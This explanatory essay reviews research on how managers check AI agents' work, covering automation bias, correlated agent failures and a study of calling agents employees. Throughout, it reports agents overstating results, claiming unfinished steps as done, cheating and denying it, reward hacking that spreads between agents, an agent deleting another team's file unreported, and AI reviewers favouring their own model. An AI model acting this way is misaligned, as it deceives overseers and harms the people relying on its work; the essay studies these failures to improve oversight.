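Managers may start out neutral or even generous towards an agent, but they probably react more sharply to its errors than to a person's. Consistent with this, one participant in the Team Agent interviews said that colleagues would take time to explain something to a struggling junior, but asked what value an agent was adding when it needed the same help.

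The experiments gave single numbers as advice, mostly to lay people who supervised nobody. The sharp reaction to an error may also be more reasonable with an AI agent than it was in the experiments. The forecasting model was known to be better on average, and one bad forecast was little evidence about the next. But when an invoice agent pays a duplicate, it may have a fault that will make it pay every duplicate until someone changes the rule. Managers are patient with a clerk's first mistake partly because they expect the clerk to learn from it, but with an agent they need to check whether anything has changed.

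### Which other agents a failure bears on

A manager who sees an invoice agent fail may also come to distrust the agent that reviews contracts. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies in which 3,724 participants learned of a failure by an AI system or a person providing a government service, then judged another AI system or person. An AI's failure lowered expectations of the other AI more than a person's failure lowered expectations of another person. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are.

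David Keller and Stephen Rice found a similar pattern in a simulated flight task in 2010. Operators tended to treat several automated aids as one system and trust them similarly, even though the aids differed in reliability. The experiment had no human comparison, so it supports the claim that distrust spreads between machines but not the claim that it spreads less between people.

Whether the leap is a mistake depends on how much the two agents share. If each fails on a share p of jobs, and their failures have correlation ρ, then the chance that the second fails on a job where the first has failed is

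p + ρ(1 − p).

The correlation between two agents' failures, ρ, ranges from 0, when one agent's failure doesn't change the other's chance of failing, to 1, when they always fail together. Barres and colleagues report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.47 between repeated runs of Astra, which can stand in for ρ between two identical copies. Astra failed 32% of single attempts, so after one copy fails a job, the chance that another copy fails the same job rises from 32% to about 64%. Part of the remaining uncertainty is chance, because the same agent can take a different course on each run.

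Different models share fewer faults than copies of the same model do. Pass rates across tasks had correlations between 0.40 and 0.78 when one model ran at two effort settings, but the correlations between different models averaged 0.23. After one copy of an agent fails, a manager can therefore reasonably suspect every other copy, but suspect an agent built on another developer's model only a little. For the same reason, a clean record on ordinary invoices is much weaker evidence when it comes from ten copies of an agent than when it comes from ten clerks. Managers can't always tell from product names whether two agents share a model, since agents sold under different brands may run on the same one.

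Agents can also share instructions, memory and access to each other's work, and seeing each other's work can spread bad conduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated as well. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The effect carried over to a fresh problem with no shared record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none. A manager who catches one agent cheating has good reason to check all those that could read its work, even if she has already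 rejected the result.

### The agent's own account of its work

A manager can often ask a trusted clerk how a job went. The answer is informative only if the clerk would have answered differently had the job gone badly. Suppose an AI agent finishes 80% of its jobs and always reports those as done. If it also reports half of its unfinished jobs as done, a report of success raises the probability that the job is finished from 80% to 89%. If it reports every job as done, the probability stays at 80%.

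In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had not seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing time, the agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and their write-ups overstated the results. A research manager who read only the write-ups would have thought the project had gone much better than it had.

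Everyday office work produces smaller versions of the problem. In CoworkerBench, agents failed 133 checks by reporting a step as done before it was, such as a refund they had only requested. They failed another 368 by stating a guess as fact. Asking agents directly may not help. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit to cheating when asked.

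Having an agent review a finished job is not much safer. Barres and colleagues showed five models the transcripts of completed workdays, without the list of checks, and asked whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five objected to fewer than 40% of the failed days. Three were much more lenient towards their own model, catching 24 to 33 percentage points fewer of its failures than the other models did on the same days. In all 30 reviews of the two days on which Astra made the unapproved offer, the models approved of its conduct.

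People also misjudge their own work. The professionals in the CoworkerBench study overestimated their scores by 27 percentage points on average, and their estimates were unrelated to their real scores. But a clerk who says he phoned the supplier usually did, and he risks his job if he is lying. A manager has less reason to accept an agent's word, and does better to look for evidence the agent did not write, such as the bank's record of a refund.

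The missing candour matters more when an agent often has something to hide, and how often it does varies enormously between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the other end of the range, cheated in 62.8%. The test covers more than fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

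The developer's name is some guide to these rates. According to Faisal, the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But models from one developer can differ widely. Gray Swan found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, both far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. The exact percentages may not carry over to invoices or schedules, which differ from the test scenarios. But if a supplier swaps one of these models for another to save money, the agent may become several times more likely to cheat while keeping the same name, job description and friendly manner.

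## Why do managers miss errors in AI work they were asked to check?

An agent's own report is weak evidence, so its manager has to check the work itself. People who check automated work still miss many of its errors. Psychologists have been studying why, mostly in aviation, since long before language models existed.

Automation bias includes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. If an AI agent that checks invoices writes memos only about discrepancies, the manager may approve a duplicate bill that has no memo. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong output without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. For example, the agent recommends rejecting a valid invoice, and the manager rejects it even though the matching purchase order is in the packet.

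Complacency means monitoring less than the situation calls for. A manager can be complacent for months without harm if the agent makes no errors in that time. She can also make a commission error without being complacent, by reading the whole packet and still siding with the agent when it is wrong. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft while automation monitored the engines. They noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. The complacency disappeared when monitoring was their only task.

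### Students in a flight simulator

In the late 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known experiments on automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one in which 80 students each completed eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

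Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events compared with 84 for the others, because the aid prevented more errors than it caused. A finance department would benefit from a similar reduction in errors if the new mistakes cost no more than the old ones, but it could end up worse off if the few invoices the agent failed to flag were the fraudulent ones.

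The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated it, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but they were asked about this afterwards and may have been explaining their own behaviour. In a second experiment, adding another crew member to help watch the instruments did not reduce either kind of error.

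In their review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on attention. Both affect experts as well as novices, and a person can look straight at a reading that contradicts the automation without taking it in. A manager reading an agent's memo often has to work out for herself what would count as a contradiction, whereas a gauge in a simulator has a marked red zone.

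### Ability and threshold

A manager who catches few errors may be unable to tell good work from bad, or she may be able to tell but need a lot of convincing before she objects. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two causes.

Suppose each packet strikes the manager as more or less suspicious. Bad packets look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and she queries any packet above some threshold. Write H for the share of bad packets she queries (her detection rate) and F for the share of good packets she queries by mistake. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both groups, then

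d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve. Her ability to tell the groups apart is d′, and c is her threshold, with zero as neutral. Some invented figures show why both are needed.

| Manager | Bad packets queried | Good packets queried | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New to the agent | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 |
| After a year without trouble | 60% | 1% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
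| Moved to contracts she doesn't understand | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0 |

The last two managers miss the same share of errors. The one who has had a quiet year can still tell good work from bad and needs only a reason to object sooner. If the firm tells the one with unfamiliar contracts to be more suspicious, she will mostly hold up more good work. Researchers who count only missed errors can't tell these two managers apart.

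### Saved effort

A better agent makes checking less worthwhile. In the invoice calculation based on Aghion and Tirole's model, the manager responded by checking less, but in the model in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a person can stop checking altogether. She either accepts the AI's advice or makes the effort to be certain of the right answer. Suppose the effort of checking offsets a tenth of what a correct decision is worth to her. If the AI has an 80% chance of being right in every case, she checks everything and makes no mistakes. If the chance is 92%, she checks nothing and 8% of her decisions are wrong, so the team makes more mistakes with the better AI.

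To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international skills survey, so he knew how well each person had done. He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. He told them how often their AI was right, let them practise, and paid a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The results below cover the last 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

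| AI's accuracy | Advice followed | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Nearly 100% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than anyone else. This is the experiment's firmest result, and it fits the model. But recruiters with the 85% AI were not measurably quicker than those with no AI, and the number of sections they clicked open hardly differed between groups. Telling people that their AI was mediocre made them work harder, but there is weaker evidence that a good AI made them lazy.

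The effect on accuracy is weaker still. The one-point difference between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point score that also counted recruiters' confidence, the 75% group scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance. In Dell'Acqua's tables, recruiters with good AI did slightly better than those with none, though the difference could be chance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular retelling in which they did worse.

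If the recruiters with the 85% AI had accepted all its advice, they would have been right about 85% of the time. Instead, they were right 74% of the time. They lost accuracy by overruling the AI, much as the recruiters who ignored Hoffman and colleagues' hiring test did. Vigilance helps only people who can see what the AI has missed, and the more experienced recruiters got most of the benefit of working harder alongside the weaker AI.

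### Rare errors

Agents that seldom fail also give their managers few errors to find, and people are more likely to miss a target when it is rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, which used a search task modelled on baggage screening, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert later found that rarity mainly raised people's threshold for reporting a target and made them give up the search sooner, while their ability to recognise a target hardly changed.

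Some of that shift is sensible. If a share p of packets is bad, the threshold that minimises total cost is

c = ln(β) ÷ d′, with β = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of querying a good packet ÷ cost of missing a bad one].

The first manager in the invented figures has a d′ of 2.6. If a missed error costs 19 times as much as a needless query and 5% of packets are bad, β is 1, her best threshold is neutral, and she should catch 90% of the errors. If a better agent lowers the share of bad packets to 1%, her best threshold rises to about 0.6 and she should catch only about 74% of the errors, but fewer bad payments get through because there are fewer errors to miss.

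A manager has to estimate how often the agent makes errors from the ones she notices. She counts packets with missed errors as good, so the agent seems more reliable than it is. She then requires even stronger evidence before flagging an error, and misses more. This continues until a complaint or an audit reveals an error she missed.

Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, described a similar decline in people who repeatedly approve agents' actions. They do good work at first, then passable work, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." He gave no figures. Hembree (2026) quotes the remark in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* and points out that Amazon sells agents and gains if customers stop insisting on human approval.

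### Checks that could not have found the fault

The explanations so far concern people who check too little. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people who did check, and recorded where the checking went wrong. Its 36 participants, who all knew some Python, each used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, had an obvious defect that made the automated checks fail on two, and had a silent defect on the other two, where it passed the checks but broke a written requirement. The instructions said plainly that the checks covered only basic functions.

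Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. They did more than the compulsory check in 65 of the 71, so most of the failures happened despite extra effort. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

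The 43 misses happened at different points:

- In 6, the participant relied on the compulsory check alone.
- In 23, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to look over its code.
- In 5, the participant tested a real risk, but the wrong one.
- In 5, the participant produced output that exposed the defect and misread it.
- In 4, the participant recognised the defect and failed to fix it.

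In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never produced evidence that could have revealed the fault. Participants did produce such evidence in 35 of the 71 tasks, and usually read it correctly, so Dissanayake and colleagues go too far when they conclude that participants never produced it.

The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked, which the study measured with ratings. Behavioural oversight is the checking they can be seen doing, such as running tests, rereading the requirements or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect, which people can fail to do even when they score highly on the other two.

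People's confidence barely indicated whether they had missed a defect. In the first round, it averaged 4.30 out of 5 on the silent defects they fixed and 4.12 on those they did not, and 34 of the 43 misses came with a rating of 4 or 5. The share of defects that people fixed ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Self-rated thoroughness was a better indicator, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they fixed.

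Visible activity was also a poor guide to how well people were checking. They spent nearly twice as long on the defects they fixed as on those they didn't (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but they spent more of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. A firm that judged its reviewers by clicks and comments would undervalue some of their best work.

Both ability and threshold seem to have played a part. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, which suggests a difference in ability. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, perhaps because a single success made them less suspicious. The second group had only six people, so the contrast is a hint at most. Calculating d′ would also require knowing how often participants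 suspected correct code.

The tasks were short and the researchers planted the defects. One participant said the work felt low-stakes and not worth more effort. A manager who could lose her job over a payment would presumably try harder, but she could do so and still not know which test to run.

### Work that looks finished

An AI agent's bad work looks as finished as its good work, so the manager doesn't get the warning that a clerk's half-finished spreadsheet would give. The review *Augmentation or erosion* says it is plausible that fluent, confident language worsens automation bias, but notes that none of the medical studies it covers tested this directly.

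The closest evidence comes from a study of physicians checking an AI's citations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians, nearly all of whom had finished their dermatology residency, each answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. With the AI's help, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

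When a physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time if at least one citation seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did. When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician switched 65% of the time with apparent support and 8% without it. In signal detection terms, apparent support mostly lowered the physicians' threshold for agreeing with the AI and did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

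The citations were not randomised, though, and the dangerous case, in which the physician was right, the AI was wrong and a source appeared to support the AI, occurred only 23 times. A physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may also have read its sources more generously. Real support is still useful information for a manager. In the same study, the AI was right 93% of the time when most of the raters saw a supporting citation, and 66% of the time when they did not. It would be a mistake for a manager to ignore a source, but she has to open it to check that it supports the answer.

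Checking an AI's work takes effort. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, and explanations of its reasoning sometimes make them trust wrong recommendations more.

### Lost skill and missing context

People may not know enough to judge work they did not do. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants knew what the code should produce but did not fully understand how it worked, and accepted it after running the tests. Less skilled participants caught fewer defects but were not correspondingly less confident. Programming skill helped, while extensive experience with AI agents made no difference. People practise programming less when an agent does it for them, and an interviewee in the same project said her own coding was getting rusty.

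Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators skilled, yet still relies on them in the situations that require the most skill. An accountant promoted from processing invoices to supervising an invoice agent still remembers what a doctored bill looks like, but her successor may never have processed bills and may not recognize a doctored one.

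Skill only partly protects people from accepting an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right, but still only 46% when it was wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so results with a real AI may differ.

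Experts can also miss errors when they lack context. A manager may know accounting thoroughly but not know that the agent skipped a document it could not open, and she may be unable to tell this from a well-written memo.

### Why some trials find little bias

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant randomised trial of professionals using a language model. All the physicians had training in AI and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o. One group received error-free advice and the other received some advice that was wrong. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic accuracy and the second scored 14 percentage points lower, with a gap of 18.3 points in choosing the best diagnosis. Both groups had AI, so the trial measures the harm done by bad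 advice, which training did not prevent. The newsletter instead presents the difference as harm done by exposure to AI.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial that seems to directly contradict the idea that people miss errors in AI work they check. Pathologists read cases with and without an AI, and they lost accuracy by adopting its error in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%).

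Much of the difference comes from the denominators the researchers used. Chanda and colleagues' physicians gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3%, which is ten times the pathologists' rate across all decisions. But the physicians had only 48 chances to make this mistake, and they made it in 35% of them. The pathologists' AI was wrong only 120 times, and they adopted its error in 10% of those cases. By this measure the physicians did three or four times worse than the pathologists. Even that overstates the gap, because the 120 cases include some that the pathologists would have got wrong anyway. When a firm reports that its managers are rarely misled, the low rate mostly reflects how rarely its agent is wrong.

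The remaining difference probably has several causes. Pathologists train for years to read slides, and they had the slides in front of them. The lung model produced its errors itself, and some may have been easy for a specialist to spot, whereas Qazi and colleagues chose the errors their physicians would see. Dratsch and colleagues began with only correct suggestions, then made 30% of the later ones wrong. That design is good for revealing a bias, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the bias causes harm in a clinic.

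*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary clinical practice, also found no sign that doctors were copying. When its researchers read the doctors' notes, they could tell whether a chatbot had prepared the consultation hardly better than chance. This suggests that doctors weren't copying wholesale, but it is weak evidence that they caught errors, because doctors who ignored the chatbot would have written the same notes.

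The finance manager is in a worse position than the pathologist on most of these points. She seldom works out her own answer before seeing the agent's, and she may wait months to learn that a payment was wrong. She might also read a packet differently if the firm had introduced the agent as a colleague with a job title, but none of these experiments set out to test that.

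## Do managers check AI work as closely as human work?

In an ordinary office, it is hard to compare how closely a manager checks an AI agent and a human clerk, because the two do different jobs and make different mistakes. A manager who spends less time on the agent's work may be careless, or that work may be easier to check. Wiles and colleagues avoided this problem by giving managers identical documents to review but telling them different things about who wrote the documents. Software projects offer a larger but messier record, because the same people often publicly review changes by both humans and AI agents.

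### Identical documents, different authors

Bedard registered the experiment to run from 9 to 16 January 2026. The researchers invited the 1,261 HR and finance managers who had just answered their survey about AI employees, and 857 took part. After dropping 44 who failed an attention check, they analysed 813 responses. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budget documents.

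Each manager first read one of three introductions, assigned at random:

- **AI tool:** the manager had drafted the documents with an AI tool that she had recently started using.
- **AI employee:** ALEX-3, an AI employee, had drafted them. It had joined her team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organisational chart.
- **Human employee:** Alex had drafted them. He or she had also joined six months earlier as a direct report, after a similar job at another company, and was on the chart too.

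The researchers scored each review on two things: the manager's detection rate and her precision (the share of her flags that marked real errors). A manager who flags every line has a perfect detection rate but is no help to anyone, so the main measure, the F1 score, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate).

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, 8 of which are errors. Her precision is 67% (8 of 12), her detection rate is 40% (8 of 20), and her F1 score is 0.50. The real managers' results were close to these. Only the 713 managers who submitted reviewed documents have an F1 score, but the share who submitted nothing was similar for all three introductions.

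Managers could also ask for someone else to review the documents. When this was free, 97% of those in the AI tool group asked for it, so the researchers offered the choice again with a stake. A manager who asked for another review gained three reward tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if she had caught more than half. If she declined, her tickets stayed the same. If q is the chance that she caught fewer than half, asking earns her on average

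3q − 3(1 − q) = 6q − 3 tickets,

so she should ask whenever she thinks she probably missed most of the errors. Lastly, each manager divided 100 points of accountability for the documents between herself, her team, the organisation's leadership, the AI system and anyone else.

### No difference on average

Across all the managers, the stated author made no significant difference to how well they checked the work. The average F1 score was 0.48 for all three stated authors. Managers caught an average of 41% of the errors, and missed most of them whether the work was attributed to an AI or a person.

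Calling the AI an employee instead of a tool changed the F1 score by −0.3 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval about −4 to +3), so a large average effect on the score is unlikely. The escalation result is less precise. When a second review carried a stake, 46% of the AI tool group asked for one, and the share was 2 percentage points higher in the AI employee group (interval about −6 to +11).

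Managers checked human and AI work equally closely, but they were much more willing to let a human make decisions. All the managers saw the same flawed documents and were asked how much authority an assistant like theirs should have. In the AI tool group, 43% would let the assistant make at least some decisions without human involvement. The share was 23 points higher when the assistant was human and 6 points higher when it was an AI employee, though the 6-point difference could be chance.

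The average may understate the label's effect on managers who noticed it. Afterwards, only about three-quarters of managers in the AI tool and human groups could correctly say who had drafted the documents, compared with 89% in the AI employee group.

### Managers whose firms list agents on charts

Wiles and colleagues expected the label "AI employee" to matter mainly in firms where AI has such a role, since managers elsewhere may take it as a figure of speech. They therefore looked separately at managers who said in the survey that their organisation lists AI agents on organisational or workflow charts. For the other managers, the label again made little difference to checking or escalation. The table shows the results for managers at firms that list agents, with each estimated effect added to the AI tool average.

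| Outcome at firms that list agents | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Errors detected | 37% | 30% | 42% |
| Asked for a second review with a stake | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Accountability assigned to oneself | 51% | 42% | 57% |
| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% | 0% |

The managers who thought an AI employee had written the documents found fewer errors, asked for more help and felt less accountable. Their F1 score fell by 7 points, or about 16%. The human label moved all three results the other way, so the managers were not simply carrying over habits from supervising people.

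Wiles offers a possible explanation in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. People who find an error in a spreadsheet think they made it themselves, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to think Steve made it. She also says managers assume their organisation would not have assigned them a bad AI employee. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass mentions a firm that named its agent Kevin, where people who see an error ask why Kevin made it.

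Wiles describes the extra escalation as "kicking it down the road." In a later version of the paper, which the blogger Ragnar Heil summarised in November 2026, Wiles and colleagues call it a "hot potato" effect. They note that asking for another review "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone", which may reduce her share of the blame.

But the managers may also have escalated because they knew they had checked badly. The tickets rewarded this, and in the March tables the AI employee label made managers at these firms about 17 points more likely to choose correctly between escalating and signing off. A manager who has missed most of the errors does better to ask for help than to sign off.

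The experiment did not include a second reviewer, so it did not test whether the help would make up for the weaker checking. If a colleague as good as the first manager did every requested review, and the two missed errors independently, together they would find about 45% of the errors under the AI employee label and 49% under the AI tool label. Escalation would close about half of the gap, but colleagues would have to do 22 more reviews for every hundred managers. Real reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so the true gain would be smaller. In Skitka's flight simulator, adding another crew member did not reduce errors.

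### How strong the subgroup result is

The result comes from a small sample. If the 813 managers resembled the full survey, about 190 of them worked at firms that list agents, or a little over 60 for each stated author. The label's effect on the F1 score was 8.4 points worse at these firms than elsewhere, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 16 points. The paper's figures show 90% intervals, which are narrower. The strongest result is for escalation, where the label's effect was 25 points larger at firms that list agents, with an interval from 8 to 42. The differences in accountability are significant only at the 10% level.

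The researchers could also divide the sample in several ways, and according to Heil, whether the firm lists agents was not the main split they had registered in advance. The analysis plan isn't public. Bedard's registration shows that they balanced the three groups by profession, frequency of reviewing and use of AI, but not by whether the firm lists agents, so chance differences between the groups are more likely among people whose firms do.

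Firms chose whether to list agents, so something else about them, such as their size or industry, might explain why the label mattered at those that did. Wiles and colleagues found that neither daily AI use, the technology industry nor firm size produced the same pattern. They do not report a similar check for seniority, although 43% of respondents at firms that list agents were in the lowest of three management ranks, compared with 30% elsewhere. At firms that list agents, 18% of respondents also said their organisation discourages AI use, compared with 9% elsewhere. Large firms may send mixed messages, or some respondents may have answered carelessly.

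The introductions also differed in more than the label. The AI tool was new to the manager and she had used it herself, while ALEX-3 had been on her team for six months and had produced the drafts. A sensible manager might check a colleague of six months less closely than a tool she started using last week. Alex and ALEX-3 are easier to compare because both had the same tenure.

The detailed tables come from a March 2026 version marked preliminary, but the main figures have barely changed. HCAMag reports the same 16% fall in error detection for the July version, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. Heil reports 17% for the later version, with the same changes in escalation and accountability. Most of the authors work for BCG, so an independent replication would be useful, although a consultancy that profits from enthusiasm about agents has no obvious motive to invent this problem.

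The experiment gives good evidence that the label has little effect on most managers, fair evidence that it increases escalation at firms that list agents, and weaker evidence that managers at those firms miss more errors. A fairly inexpensive replication that recruited only from such firms could settle the last point.

Many people who have heard of the study will have a different impression, because some accounts leave out that the label had no detectable effect on average. BCG's summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee. It mentions the study's 1,200 managers but not that this result comes from a subgroup. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) also omits the average result, and it says the AI employee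 group worried more about losing their jobs. In the March tables, however, the label had no detectable effect on this worry. The survey did find more of it where leaders present AI as a teammate, but that is only a correlation. HCAMag and Krass both report that the label made little difference for most managers.

### The dispute over calling agents employees

Leaders who call agents employees usually hope to speed up adoption. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues write that leaders expect the label to make AI feel less foreign to workers, or to signal ambition to investors and customers. Fuller also expects treating agents like employees to improve adoption, because it presents an agent as the solution to a concrete frustration at work. Ema, which sells AI employees, argues in *Should AI Employees Appear on Your Org Chart?* that listing agents creates accountability because people can see them.

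The experiment found that the label had no effect on managers' intention to adopt AI. But about 90% of the AI tool group already wanted to adopt it, which left little room for an increase, and reading one paragraph about ALEX-3 is a poor substitute for working with an agent for months. The label might still help with reluctant staff, though it can also provoke them. Rogelberg recalls that the software company Lattice announced in 2024 that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like human workers, then partly backed down after a backlash.

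Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, argue that the skills of managing people carry over to AI agents. Their main example is Claude Research, a system by the AI company Anthropic in which a lead agent divides a question among several others. Anthropic found that the lead agent had to give the others a clear objective, an output format, guidance on tools, and boundaries, much as a manager does when delegating. Running the agents in parallel made research 90% faster. The agents also did better when they wrote their findings to shared files instead of passing everything through the lead agent. They were poorly suited to tasks whose parts depended heavily on one another.

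Schneier and Sanders conclude from this that managers of mixed teams should give agents work that is quick or easy to split up, and pass unusual cases to people. Handoffs should include enough written context for either a person or an AI to continue the work. Managers should also keep measuring how people and agents perform together, since agents change faster than people do. This advice is sensible, but the evidence comes mainly from agents directing other agents, so it shows how to get better work out of agents but reveals little about whether a human manager will notice bad work.

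*Barings, Boeing, and Bots* is more doubtful about the analogy, arguing that people have learned to spot evasion, inexperience and poor judgement in one another, but not fabricated evidence, subtly corrupted code or an agent that agrees with whatever its manager believes. If so, a good manager of people may bring the wrong instincts to an agent's work, such as waiting for signs of hesitation that never come.

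The two sides are mostly talking about different things, so they disagree less than they appear to. Fuller, like Schneier and Sanders, recommends management practices such as clear roles, boundaries and regular evaluation. Wiles and colleagues tested giving agents a name and a place on the organisation chart, and found some harm. A finance department could give its invoice agent a written role and a monthly review without calling it a colleague. Kropp told Rogelberg that the researchers do not tell firms to keep agents off the chart, only to expect the change in behaviour and manage it. Wiles wants every agent to have a human owner who is responsible for its mistakes.

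Knowing that an employee used AI can also make supervisors trust the employee's report less. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments by Samuel Meyers and colleagues in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. The supervisors knew whether the employee had used AI, but were not judging the quality of the work. They trusted the report 68% of the time when the employee had not used AI and 24% of the time when the employee had. The experiments measured trust, so the supervisors might still have checked both reports equally well. But such a large drop in trust gives employees a good reason to hide their use of AI, and if they do, the manager of a mixed team cannot tell whether she is checking a person's work or an AI's.

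### Who reviews the code

Programmers usually propose a change to shared software as a "pull request", which others can review before the project accepts it. AI agents now submit pull requests too, and the website GitHub keeps a public record of the reviewers' comments. Most reviewers are not managers, but like managers, they decide whether someone else's work is good enough to use.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared submissions by agents and humans within the same set of projects, each with at least 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity). AI did much of the reviewing. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the researchers' counts.

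| | Agent submissions | Human submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Share that received any review | 71% | 65% |
| Reviewed by AI only (share of those reviewed) | 58% | 53% |
| Reviewed by humans only (share of those reviewed) | 8% | 25% |
| Reviewed by both (share of those reviewed) | 34% | 22% |
| A human took part (share of all submissions) | 30% | 31% |
| Human review comments per submission | 0.43 | 0.74 |

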